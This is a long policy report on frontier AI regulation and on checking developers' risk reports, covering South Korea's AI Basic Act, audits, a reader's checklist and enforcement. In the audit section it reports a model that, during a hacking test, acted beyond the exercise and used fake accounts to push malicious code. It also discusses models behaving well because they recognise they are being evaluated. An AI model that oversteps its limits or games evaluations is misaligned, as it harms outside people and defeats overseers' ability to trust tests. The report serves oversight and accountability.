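South Korea's AI Basic Act and its implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026. Officials described the Act's safety duties for frontier AI as a world first (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*), which is generous, since the EU's duties for systemic-risk models had applied since August 2025 and California's law since 1 January.

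*South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a guide by the law firm Cooley, explains that AI trained with at least 10^26 FLOP counts as "high-performance". The safety duties in Article 32 apply only if the AI also uses cutting-edge technology and risks a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights, according to BSA's *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), a response to a draft government notice on how to carry out the article. BSA is a software industry group whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

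A company that meets all three conditions must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's life, and set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. It must then submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT.

#### Would the example release be covered?

The Act can apply to conduct abroad that affects the South Korean market, according to the law firm Baker Botts. A launch limited to the United States and Europe probably wouldn't have that effect, but the company would probably be covered if it also offered the model to South Korean customers. The model's 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP is well above the threshold, and the company would struggle to argue that the model posed no serious risk after it had crossed the company's own danger threshold for cyberattacks. A foreign company without an office in the country must also appoint a local agent, according to DLA Piper's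 *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*.

The deadline for the results is less clear. Baker Botts describes an earlier draft notice that gave companies three months from "confirmation" to submit their first results, then required yearly submissions and an update within a month of any material change or new risk. If confirmation meant the day the training run passed the threshold, 4 March 2027, the first results would be due on 4 June. If it meant the end of training on 1 May, they would be due on 1 August, the day of release. The ministry would then have no more time to read them before launch than the AI Office has to read a Model Report.

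#### The draft notice of August 2026

The draft notice that BSA responded to in August 2026 would require three reports after a safety incident. A company would have to send the first within 24 hours of learning of the incident, whereas California allows 15 days. The company would then have 7 days from that report to describe its initial response, and 15 days to explain the cause, the damage and how it would prevent a repeat.

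BSA objects that the draft does not specify whether the 24 hours start when a company suspects an incident or when it confirms one. It also considers the definition of risk too broad, because basic rights under the South Korean constitution include property and the choice of occupation. A company might respond by assessing fewer risks to have fewer incidents to report. BSA has an interest in lighter duties, but both points are reasonable, and a clearer definition of serious harm would address much of the second.

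The draft would also be harsh on companies that modify existing models. The version of the example model with 250 billion active parameters took 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is below the threshold, so the example company would have no duties under Article 32 for that version. If a South Korean company trained it further with another 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, the total would reach the threshold of 10^26. If this counted as a "substantial change", a phrase the draft does not define, and the other two conditions were met, the second company would have to assess risks from the original training, which it never saw. Limiting its duty to the risks of its own changes, as BSA proposes, would be fairer, but then nobody would have to assess the original training.

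BSA asked the ministry to postpone the notice until an expert group finishes reviewing the Act. The ministry set up the group in March 2026. BSA takes part in it and expects it to consider whether compute is still the right test.

#### The first year of enforcement

The government has prioritized guidance over punishment in the Act's first year (심, 2026, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례*). That year ends on 22 January 2027, ten days before the example company starts training, so the company should not count on the same leniency.

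The ministry's help desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September 2026, 212 of them about the Act's transparency duties, such as labelling AI-generated content (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). Companies were also unsure when their products counted as "high-impact" AI, a separate class with its own duties. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that one system could be both high-performance and high-impact, and would then have to meet both sets of rules.

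Critics disagree about whether the Act is too strict or too weak. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the US technology policy think tank ITIF, criticizes the Act's blunt compute thresholds and its reporting requirements, which focus on process instead of performance. Min, in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite*, calls the Act "largely an empty shell" and expects privacy law to do most of the regulating. Both could be right, since a law can create a lot of paperwork and still change little. DLA Piper describes the minister's power to inspect companies and order them to suspend or correct their activities, and the Act's effect will depend largely on how the minister uses it.

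### Clearance compared with notice

| | China | South Korea | EU and California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the launch have to wait for officials? | Yes, in practice | No | No |
| Who decides what test result is good enough? | A national standard | The developer, subject to the minister's orders | The developer, though the Commission can step in |
| What do officials mainly learn about? | Content, training data and user protection | Risks to life, safety and basic rights | Systemic or catastrophic risks |

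A company that has notified the European Commission can release the example model even if the Commission is too busy to look at it, but a company that needs clearance from the Chinese regulator has to wait until the regulator acts. Defenders of clearance can fairly argue that the developer should bear the burden of a slow review, because it chose to build the model and has the best evidence about it.

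Critics can reply that officials have a reason to be slow, because they get blamed for approving a harmful product but seldom for delaying a useful one. Officials can also withhold clearance for reasons other than safety. China's review is strong evidence for this concern, since its longest lists of questions are about politics and discrimination. In other countries, courts and published reasons would limit such misuse, but officials would still be tempted.

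China's totals show that hundreds of services a year can get through a clearance system, but they leave out companies that gave up or never applied, so they can't be used to measure how much the system slows companies down. China lets apps register locally if they build on a model with a completed filing, which probably prevents a good deal of delay. Any country that adopted clearance would need a similar rule, or officials would have to review the same model hundreds of times.

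Clearance can be at least as predictable as a voluntary system. A company applying in China knows the pass marks in advance, whereas OpenAI had no published criteria to meet when the White House asked it to limit GPT-5.6. But China's risk categories are vague, so a company that can count its model's refusals still can't be sure what officials will regard as harming the national image. The EU's notice is easier to plan for because it depends on a compute figure rather than an official's judgment.

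Chinese officials probably learn more about a model's training data than their counterparts in California do, but less about whether it could help someone attack a hospital's network. To learn that, they would have to add tests of dangerous capabilities to the review. They could add these without making companies wait for clearance, as the EU does with the Model Report. Requiring clearance would also let officials hold back a model that did badly on the tests. That requirement would be easier to justify for the few models that might be that dangerous than for every public chatbot.

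## Checking a developer's report: outside audits and signs of an inadequate report

On 1 August 2027 the example company reports that its model crossed the company's cyber threshold, stayed below the other two, and is safe to release with a filter on hacking requests. The company chose the thresholds, ran most of the tests and wrote the summary. No US state requires an outsider to check any of it before launch. Illinois will require an annual audit from 2028, a federal draft would license auditors, and six leading developers have promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026. Until those audits produce results, readers have to judge a report mostly by what it includes and leaves out.

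### Illinois's annual audit

Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, a large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with section 10 of the Act. Section 10 requires the developer to follow a framework, publish transparency reports, send internal-use summaries and avoid false statements. The auditor must check whether the developer followed the incident procedures in its own framework, but not whether it met the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, because that deadline is in section 15.

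The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later. For the example company, the 90 days end on 2 May 2027, so the January date applies. The Act sets no date for finishing the audit. If the company hired an auditor on 3 January 2028 and received the report on 3 July, it would have 30 days to publish it. The deadline would be 2 August 2028, a year and a day after the release. The Act also doesn't specify what period an audit covers, so the company might argue that the first one need not cover the release.

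Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. The company can pay for the audit but can't make the payment, or its size, depend on the results. The auditor needs people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can require the auditor to read sensitive material on company premises and can restrict notes and copies.

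The auditor's report must state whether the company substantially complied, explain any material deviation and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real power. It must also describe the auditor's methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest. The company publishes a summary and a redacted copy. The state agency and the attorney general also get the redacted copy, but the audit provisions give them no clear right to see the redacted text.

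*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that industry groups including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress opposed the requirement as premature because there were no certified auditors, auditing methods or agreed safety standards. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, then dropped it after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry. The Center replies that the 2028 start leaves time to prepare and that the law will create demand for auditors. This addresses the shortage of auditors well but the lack of standards less well, because the Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", most of which have yet to be written for frontier AI. The Center suggests that the state agency issue non-binding guidance.

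*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law, Becoming First State to Mandate Independent Third-Party* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies run a trial audit before the law requires one in 2028. The example company could commission the trial audit in the autumn of 2027, while its staff still remember how they made the release decision.

### Licensed auditors in the Great American AI Act

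The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft, would create a class of licensed auditors called independent verification organisations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a large frontier developer would have to hire one within a year of enactment and every six months after that.

Besides checking compliance, as auditors in Illinois do, these auditors would assess whether the developer's safeguards are adequate against catastrophic risks. Their reports would have to describe the limits of the assessment and any "failure, deficiency, or material weakness" they found. CAISI's director could order an extra audit after a critical safety incident or a substantial change to a model, so the example company's November update, which improves the model's hacking, might lead to an early audit. An auditing organisation might also have to correct an earlier finding if new information undermined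 it.

Congress has not passed the draft. Virginia has only ordered a study of such organisations, though earlier versions of its bill would have licensed them.

### The White House Accord

The joint commitment that six leading developers signed on 29 September 2026 also goes by the name White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after President Trump's preferred term for AI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the accord calls for four layers of oversight:

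- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop it from hacking systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above

The accord set no dates, but the White House published some in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for the controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The December list names SpaceX in place of xAI.

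The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before they have the standards the auditors will apply. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. None of the four layers includes publishing the auditors' findings.

The accord creates no legal duty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed that it was only "a start". The example company is not a signatory, so it has no moral duty under the accord either. Even so, the third layer is a better check than the Illinois audit, because controls can follow a company's written procedure perfectly and still fail to stop a model.

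| | Illinois | Great American AI Act (draft) | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor examines | Whether the company met its legal duties and followed its framework | The same, and whether its safeguards are adequate | Whether its controls work |
| How often | Every year from 2028 | Every six months | No set interval |
| Who can be an auditor | Anyone competent with no financial interest in the company | Licensed organisations only | Anyone independent |
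| Who sees the findings | The public and the state, with redactions | Enforcement authorities, under rules in the draft | The board committee |

### An audit of compliance is not a finding of safety

Suppose the example company's framework promises that outsiders will test the model's hacking ability for 20 working days and that senior staff will approve the release. An Illinois auditor would look for the testers' contract and a record of the approval. If both existed, the auditor would report that the company complied, no matter how high it had set its cyber threshold. A competitor that skipped a monthly meeting it had promised to hold would fail the audit even if its model were harmless.

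The NYU Stern Center calls the Illinois audit relatively modest for this reason. It also points out that some frameworks are too vague to audit. One company writes that it "may also solicit external expert input", so it would comply even if it consulted no experts.

A company can also move its stronger promises outside the scope of an audit. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised Anthropic for adding a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, with no binding provisions on internal use of its models. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Wanting flexibility is reasonable for a company whose methods change every few months, but if the legal framework contains less than the voluntary policy, a clean audit shows only that the company kept its weaker promises.

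Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that developers should not be the only ones to set safety standards, and makes this a minimum condition for any federal law. An outside standard would give auditors something firmer to check against, but nobody knows how to write all of it yet. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims about it that an outsider could clearly prove or disprove. A good score on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to do well on such tests.

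For now, an auditor can certify compliance with some confidence but can offer only an expert opinion about safety. Both are useful, but a reader who sees "independently audited" on a system card should check which one the auditor provided.

### A reader's checklist

The table lists six things to look for in a report, what the example company might write about each, and what should make a reader suspicious.

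| What to look for | A useful answer | A warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Did the tests cover the released version? | "We tested the 1 August version with and without its filter" | Results from "an earlier version", with no account of what changed |
| Who did the testing? | A named outside team that can publish its findings | "External experts" |
| How much testing was there? | "5 to 30 July, 400 runs" | No dates or number of runs |
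| What access did testers have? | The model without safeguards, and internal records | The public chatbot only |
| What was the threshold? | "It completed 14 of 20 intrusions; our threshold is 10" | "We found the risk acceptable" |
| What did the company withhold? | A note on each redaction and whether it affects the conclusion | No mention of redactions, or a note that everything important is confidential |

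The best public evidence of how much these details matter comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic's August 2026 report is more than 80 pages long, far beyond what any state requires. If a report that long has serious gaps, shorter ones from other companies probably do too.

#### The version and the conditions

In 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute left internet access on, as it usually did at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve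 malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

The testers had switched off the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses on general-release models such as Fable 5, so the result does not show how often ordinary customers would see such behaviour. A report should give results both with and without safeguards.

A model may also behave well because it has recognised the test. Newer models did better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. The newer models could have been trained better, or they could have been more aware of being evaluated. Testers can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right, and the two predict very different behaviour after release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the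 company believes.

A careful report should at least give the share of runs in which the model mentioned that it might be in a test, and compare its behaviour in realistic and obviously artificial settings. A low share is only mildly reassuring, since a model could suspect that it is being tested without mentioning it.

#### The testers and their time

The number of test runs is often more informative than the number of days. Suppose the example model would attack an outside system in 1 of every 100 runs. A team that did 43 runs, as in the British exercise, would have a 65% chance of seeing no attacks. With 400 runs, that chance would fall to about 2%. In either case, a team that saw none could truthfully report "We observed no attacks", although 1 run in 100 would mean a great many attacks once millions of people used the model.

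Reviews of documents vary just as much in depth. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their October review for METR relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents a pilot exercise that examined the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a four-week window. A system card could describe either as an "external review by METR", so readers can't judge a review's depth from that phrase alone.

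The timing of outside reviews also matters. The August report assessed the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, and METR published its reviews of the report more than three months later, on 20 October and 5 November. Reviews that late can improve the next report, but they can't inform a decision to release a model in July.

#### Access

Each time METR saw more material, it learned something that readers of the public report could not have known. In October it had access to the internal version of the report, and the examples in it made METR think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

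For the November reviews, METR had the private report and extensive other data. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had announced on 15 October that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, six METR staff could use company hardware, desks and nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic had a veto over the October review but didn't use it.

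Anthropic's reason for the arrangement is that publishing everything relevant to safety would help attackers or competitors. An insider who can speak publicly is a sensible substitute for full publication, provided the company lets them explain the conclusions.

#### The threshold

Anthropic said in its public August report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97 (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

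The public sentence was probably true, but a reader who saw only "not yet" would have assumed a comfortable margin, while Anthropic's own staff thought the odds were close to even. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A report should give the estimate, the threshold and the uncertainty, particularly when the estimate is near the threshold.

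Readers also have to check whether the developer has changed its thresholds. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed changes since the previous report, including updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold, but without the earlier report, readers can't tell whether a model that stayed below this year's threshold would have crossed last year's.

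Frameworks differ in how exact their thresholds are. In the Carnegie study, Singer and colleagues name the level of detail in frameworks as one of the early choices that will determine how California manages AI risks for years. An auditor has nothing to check if a framework has too little detail, but too much can tie a company to tests that are out of date within months. A threshold is reasonably exact if two people with the same results would agree on which side of it the model falls. The example company could meet this standard by fixing the score that counts as dangerous and the action that follows. It could still replace the test if it published a comparison of the old and new ones.

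#### What the company withheld

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could publish that conclusion freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers.

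METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

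That last point should lower a reader's confidence more than the redactions do. It would be easy to trust METR to read a single clear measurement correctly, but when experts could interpret the hidden evidence in several ways, other experts need to see it, and here they can't. Although outsiders can't check METR's conclusion, it still deserves much more trust than Anthropic's own word, because METR saw the records and had little reason to flatter the company.

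Anthropic's reason is also hard to dismiss, because publishing a recipe for faster AI research could make the danger worse. But Anthropic would also lose its lead, so it would want the redactions whether or not they made anyone safer. METR's spring pilot shows that secrecy on this scale isn't inevitable. None of the four companies withheld further information that was important to METR's conclusions, except where METR's report notes otherwise. However, the pilot examined a different risk and may have depended less on trade secrets.

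#### Weak evidence for a correct conclusion

A report can be inadequate even if its conclusion is right. In February 2026 Anthropic reported a very low risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey had too few respondents, coarse questions and a framing that could sway the answers. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a negative one. In a survey of 20 people, one such mistake would shift the result by five percentage points.

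METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. A reader without METR's resources could not have corrected the report this way.

The October review followed a similar pattern. Its best guess was that the risk from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A reader should check why a company calls a model safe. If the reason is that the model can't cause a catastrophe, the conclusion needs rechecking with every release, because models improve. Concluding that a model won't cause one requires evidence about its aims that nobody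 yet knows how to collect reliably.

Anthropic responded to criticism by revising the February report. It had also revised an earlier report on sabotage by its models. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the original and revised versions of the sabotage report, with an appendix on the differences. This let readers see what had changed, which is much better than silently editing a web page.

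### Late, missing and thin reports

The easiest failure to spot is a missing report. Google opened the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled experimental, to users on 25 March 2025 and published a model card only about three weeks later. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Both companies had made the 2023 White House commitments, which left room to argue about what counted as a significant release.

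California's law has since removed the "experimental" excuse, so a developer that repeated the three-week delay with a frontier model today would be late. OpenAI's excuse would still work for a model below the compute threshold. A reader can check for a late report by comparing the date on the card with the date the first customer got access, which is often earlier than the launch announcement.

Scorecards can show which companies disclose least, but their scores can be hard to compare across years. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, rated 13 companies on a 100-point scale in December 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average was about 40, down from 58 the year before, but the two averages are not directly comparable because the researchers had changed the criteria and added companies.

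The index also covers topics like training data and how people use a model, so a company can score high without having tested well for catastrophic risks. IBM's openness is commendable, but its models are not among the most capable, so it has less to hide about dangerous abilities. For the example release, the index would be most useful for finding a topic on which the company had published nothing while its competitors had published a lot.

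### Companies choose and pay their auditors

Under both the Illinois law and the accord, the developer chooses its own auditor. Illinois bans tying the auditor's pay to the audit's results, so a developer can't pay more for a favorable report, but an auditor who writes a harsh report in 2028 may still not be hired again in 2029.

Evaluators can also have non-financial ties to developers. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it is too small, too close to Anthropic and dependent on access that the company can withdraw. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but Gyges objects that a bank can't remove its supervisor. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees.

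METR's review is useful even though METR lacks authority over Anthropic, so the objection is only partly right. METR publicly called part of Anthropic's report far from adequate, reported that most of its best evidence was redacted, and disagreed about a threshold. A captured reviewer would have been gentler. But METR can't force Anthropic to answer a question, fix a problem or continue the arrangement next year.

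Some of the closeness is unavoidable while so few people have the skills. Since working on the Carnegie study, one of its authors has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves don't suggest that the study is biased, but a rule that barred anyone with friends or former colleagues in the industry would leave almost nobody to do the audits. Anthropic's own standard is more practical. The company wants evaluators who hold no equity in it and don't depend on it financially or operationally. It also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which reduces its reliance on one reviewer, though it chose those two as well.

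#### Licensing

The Great American AI Act would let only licensed organisations do the audits. Licensing would set a minimum standard of skill, and if the government could revoke licences for careless work, auditors would risk losing more than a client. Developers would still hire their own auditors, though, and could choose the most lenient licensed organisation. Strict licensing requirements could also leave only a few large consultancies, which might have other business with the same developers.

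#### Rotation

US law already requires audit firms to replace the lead partner on a listed company's financial audit every five years. A similar limit for AI auditors would give them less reason to please a developer to win next year's contract, because they would know that the relationship was ending anyway. Changing auditors would be more disruptive than in accounting, because an AI auditor may need months to understand a company's systems, and the next one would have to start again. Replacing the lead auditor every few years while keeping the rest of the team would preserve most of that knowledge.

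#### Government spot checks

CAISI could rerun a random sample of a company's tests on the released model. Suppose the example company's report contained 40 test results, of which four were seriously wrong. If officials repeated 10 of the tests at random, they would have a 70% chance of catching at least one of the errors. The company would not know in advance which tests they would pick, so it would have a reason to get all 40 right. The draft federal Act comes closest to this, since CAISI's director could order extra audits to validate earlier findings, but the company's auditors would still carry out those audits.

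Spot checks are the strongest of these remedies because they don't depend on anyone the company hired. But they require government staff who can run the tests, and they would catch a wrong score more easily than a badly chosen threshold. Illinois could more cheaply improve audits by assigning auditors from an approved list and paying them out of the fees it already collects from large developers. The companies would still bear the cost, but auditors would no longer have to please them to get more work.

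## How the duties are enforced

An auditor who finds that the example company broke its own framework can report the breach but cannot punish the company. The European Commission has that power in the EU, and the state attorney general has it in California, New York and Illinois. By early December 2026, neither the Commission nor California had announced a fine under its frontier AI rules.

| Regime | Who can act, and how | Maximum fine | For the example company |
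|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, and restrict or withdraw it | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $27 million |
| California, SB 53 | The attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act, and Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | The attorney general can sue | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | The same |
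| South Korea, AI Basic Act | The Minister of Science and ICT can inspect a company and order it to correct or suspend its activities | 30 million won | About $20,000, if it also served South Korea |
| China, rules on generative AI services | The Cyberspace Administration and other agencies can warn a company or suspend its service | Set by other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law | None, unless it served the Chinese public |
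| US Executive Order 14409 | Nobody, under the order itself | None | None |

### The Commission's powers

The AI Office usually starts with a request for documents or information. If the answers do not show whether a provider complies, or if the Office suspects a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do it. They can ask for access to the model through a programming interface or for its source code. The Commission can then ask the provider to fix a breach, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

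The European Commission can fine a provider that breaches its duties intentionally or through negligence. It can also fine one that gives incomplete or misleading answers, refuses access to its model or ignores a request to act. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

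The 3% applies to turnover in the preceding financial year. The example company could therefore be fined up to $27 million in 2027, and up to $60 million in 2028 if its 2027 revenue reached $2 billion. For companies with turnover below €500 million, including the start-up with no revenue, the maximum is €15 million.

### State attorneys general

SB 53 penalizes four failures: not publishing or sending a required document, making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, not reporting an incident, and not following one's own framework. The amount depends on how severe the violation is. Illinois penalizes much the same failures, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. SB 53's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a start-up with no revenue must publish the seven required facts but faces no fine under SB 53 if it doesn't.

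The maximum also depends on how a court counts violations. Suppose the example company publishes no transparency report for its August release or its November update, and each missing report counts as one violation in each state. The August failure could cost $1 million in each of the three states. The November failure could cost $1 million in California and $3 million each in New York and Illinois. The total would be $10 million, or 1.1% of the company's 2026 revenue.

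The penalty for failing to file an ownership statement is much lower. In Illinois it is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees, so a company that operated for a whole year without filing would owe $365,000 plus those fees.

An attorney general can start from the company's published documents, the incident reports and internal-use summaries it sent to the state, and anything employees reveal. SB 53 adds no power to inspect models. The attorney general can issue subpoenas under older laws, but a company that resists may delay its answers for months while a court decides what it must hand over.

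#### No private right to sue

Only California's attorney general can collect SB 53's penalties, and Illinois's law expressly rules out private suits. If the example company's agent broke into a hospital, the hospital could sue for its $2 million repair bill under ordinary negligence law. It could not sue the company under the frontier laws for failing to report the incident.

This spares developers from private suits over missing paperwork, but it leaves enforcement to one office with limited staff and many other priorities. In November 2026, four nonprofits tried to avoid relying on that office by suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order rather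 than money. The plaintiffs argue that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm from models they do not fully understand.

Private plaintiffs under that law must show that they lost money or property, which will be hard for groups whose main complaint is a danger to everyone. If such a group succeeds, others could also sue under that law without waiting for the attorney general to act.

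### Whistleblower protections

It usually takes an employee to reveal that a company ignored its own test results, though an outsider can spot a missing report. California and Illinois prohibit frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Developers also can't use contracts to stop these reports. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief officers and directors every quarter. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, which is the only private claim SB 53 creates.

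A covered employee is one whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If someone altered the example company's cyber results in July 2027, the tester who noticed would be covered, but a sales engineer who heard about it from a customer would not. A contractor would not be covered either. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

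California's general whistleblower law already protects any employee who reports a breach of the law. A sales engineer, for example, could safely report a false statement in the transparency report. The law does not cover reports of a danger that breaks no law, such as a model that could attack a power grid even though its developer had fully complied with a weak framework. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section like California's, but the state's general labour law protects employees and individual contractors who report either a violation or a serious public danger, so a contractor may be better protected there than in California.

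The EU's general whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act and protects contractors and former staff as well as employees. It is less clear how much the directive would help someone dismissed in San Francisco for writing to the AI Office.

The draft Great American AI Act would protect employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal AI law, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state laws go further by requiring notice of employees' rights and an anonymous internal channel.

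### Do the fines deter?

For the example company, $1 million is about 0.1% of annual revenue, or ten hours of sales. The EU's maximum of $27 million is eleven days of sales. The company spent $324 million on computing for the training run.

These fines are large enough to make a company file its paperwork, since a transparency report costs far less than $1 million to write, but much too small to make it hold back a model. Suppose the company finds a serious flaw in late July, and obeying its framework would delay the launch by two weeks and cost $10 million in sales. If it launched anyway and California later imposed the $1 million maximum for one violation, it would still be $9 million ahead. The EU's maximum would outweigh the gain only if the company thought it had more than a 37% chance of paying it. Regulators rarely start with the maximum, so the fines deter less than these figures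 suggest.

A lawsuit can harm a company more than the fine does. It can bring internal messages into court, help customers and shareholders with their own claims, and make governments reluctant to buy from the company. But a company that expects its next model to make it dominant may accept these consequences.

The power to stop sales is a stronger deterrent than a fine. If a third of the example company's revenue came from Europe, a 60-day restriction there would cost it $49 million, nearly twice the maximum fine. Such a restriction would also hurt a start-up that had no revenue but needed a successful launch to attract investors. The export-control letter that took two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026 involved no fine, but it probably got more attention from other developers than a $1 million fine would have.

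Penalties that grow with time would help too. The Great American AI Act would allow up to $1 million per violation and treat each day as a separate violation, so a report 30 days late could cost $30 million. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the federal draft may be less strict than state law, because the states do not clearly cap a continuing violation at $1 million a day. That could be true for a company that committed many violations at once, but the draft would be far harsher than state law for a single missing report.

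Insurers might also have demanded better safety practices in return for cover. In their complaint, the nonprofits cite a warning in Anthropic's November 2026 securities filing that the insurance industry as a whole may be unable to underwrite the risk of a catastrophic AI incident. If that is right, insurers can press developers to prevent ordinary accidents but not the catastrophes that the frontier laws address.

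### The record so far

#### Allegations under SB 53

In February 2026, less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. This was the first prominent allegation under the law. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards at that rating, to protect against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI had apparently released the model without them.

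OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said that a high cyber rating required those safeguards only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. But it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the model's safety report.

By early December 2026, California had announced no action over the release. The case would be hard to win, because a court might accept the company's reading of its own unclear sentence. But a developer that explains what its framework means only when it releases a model can choose the meaning that suits that model. A regulator could reasonably insist that developers publish any clarification as a change to the framework before releasing the model.

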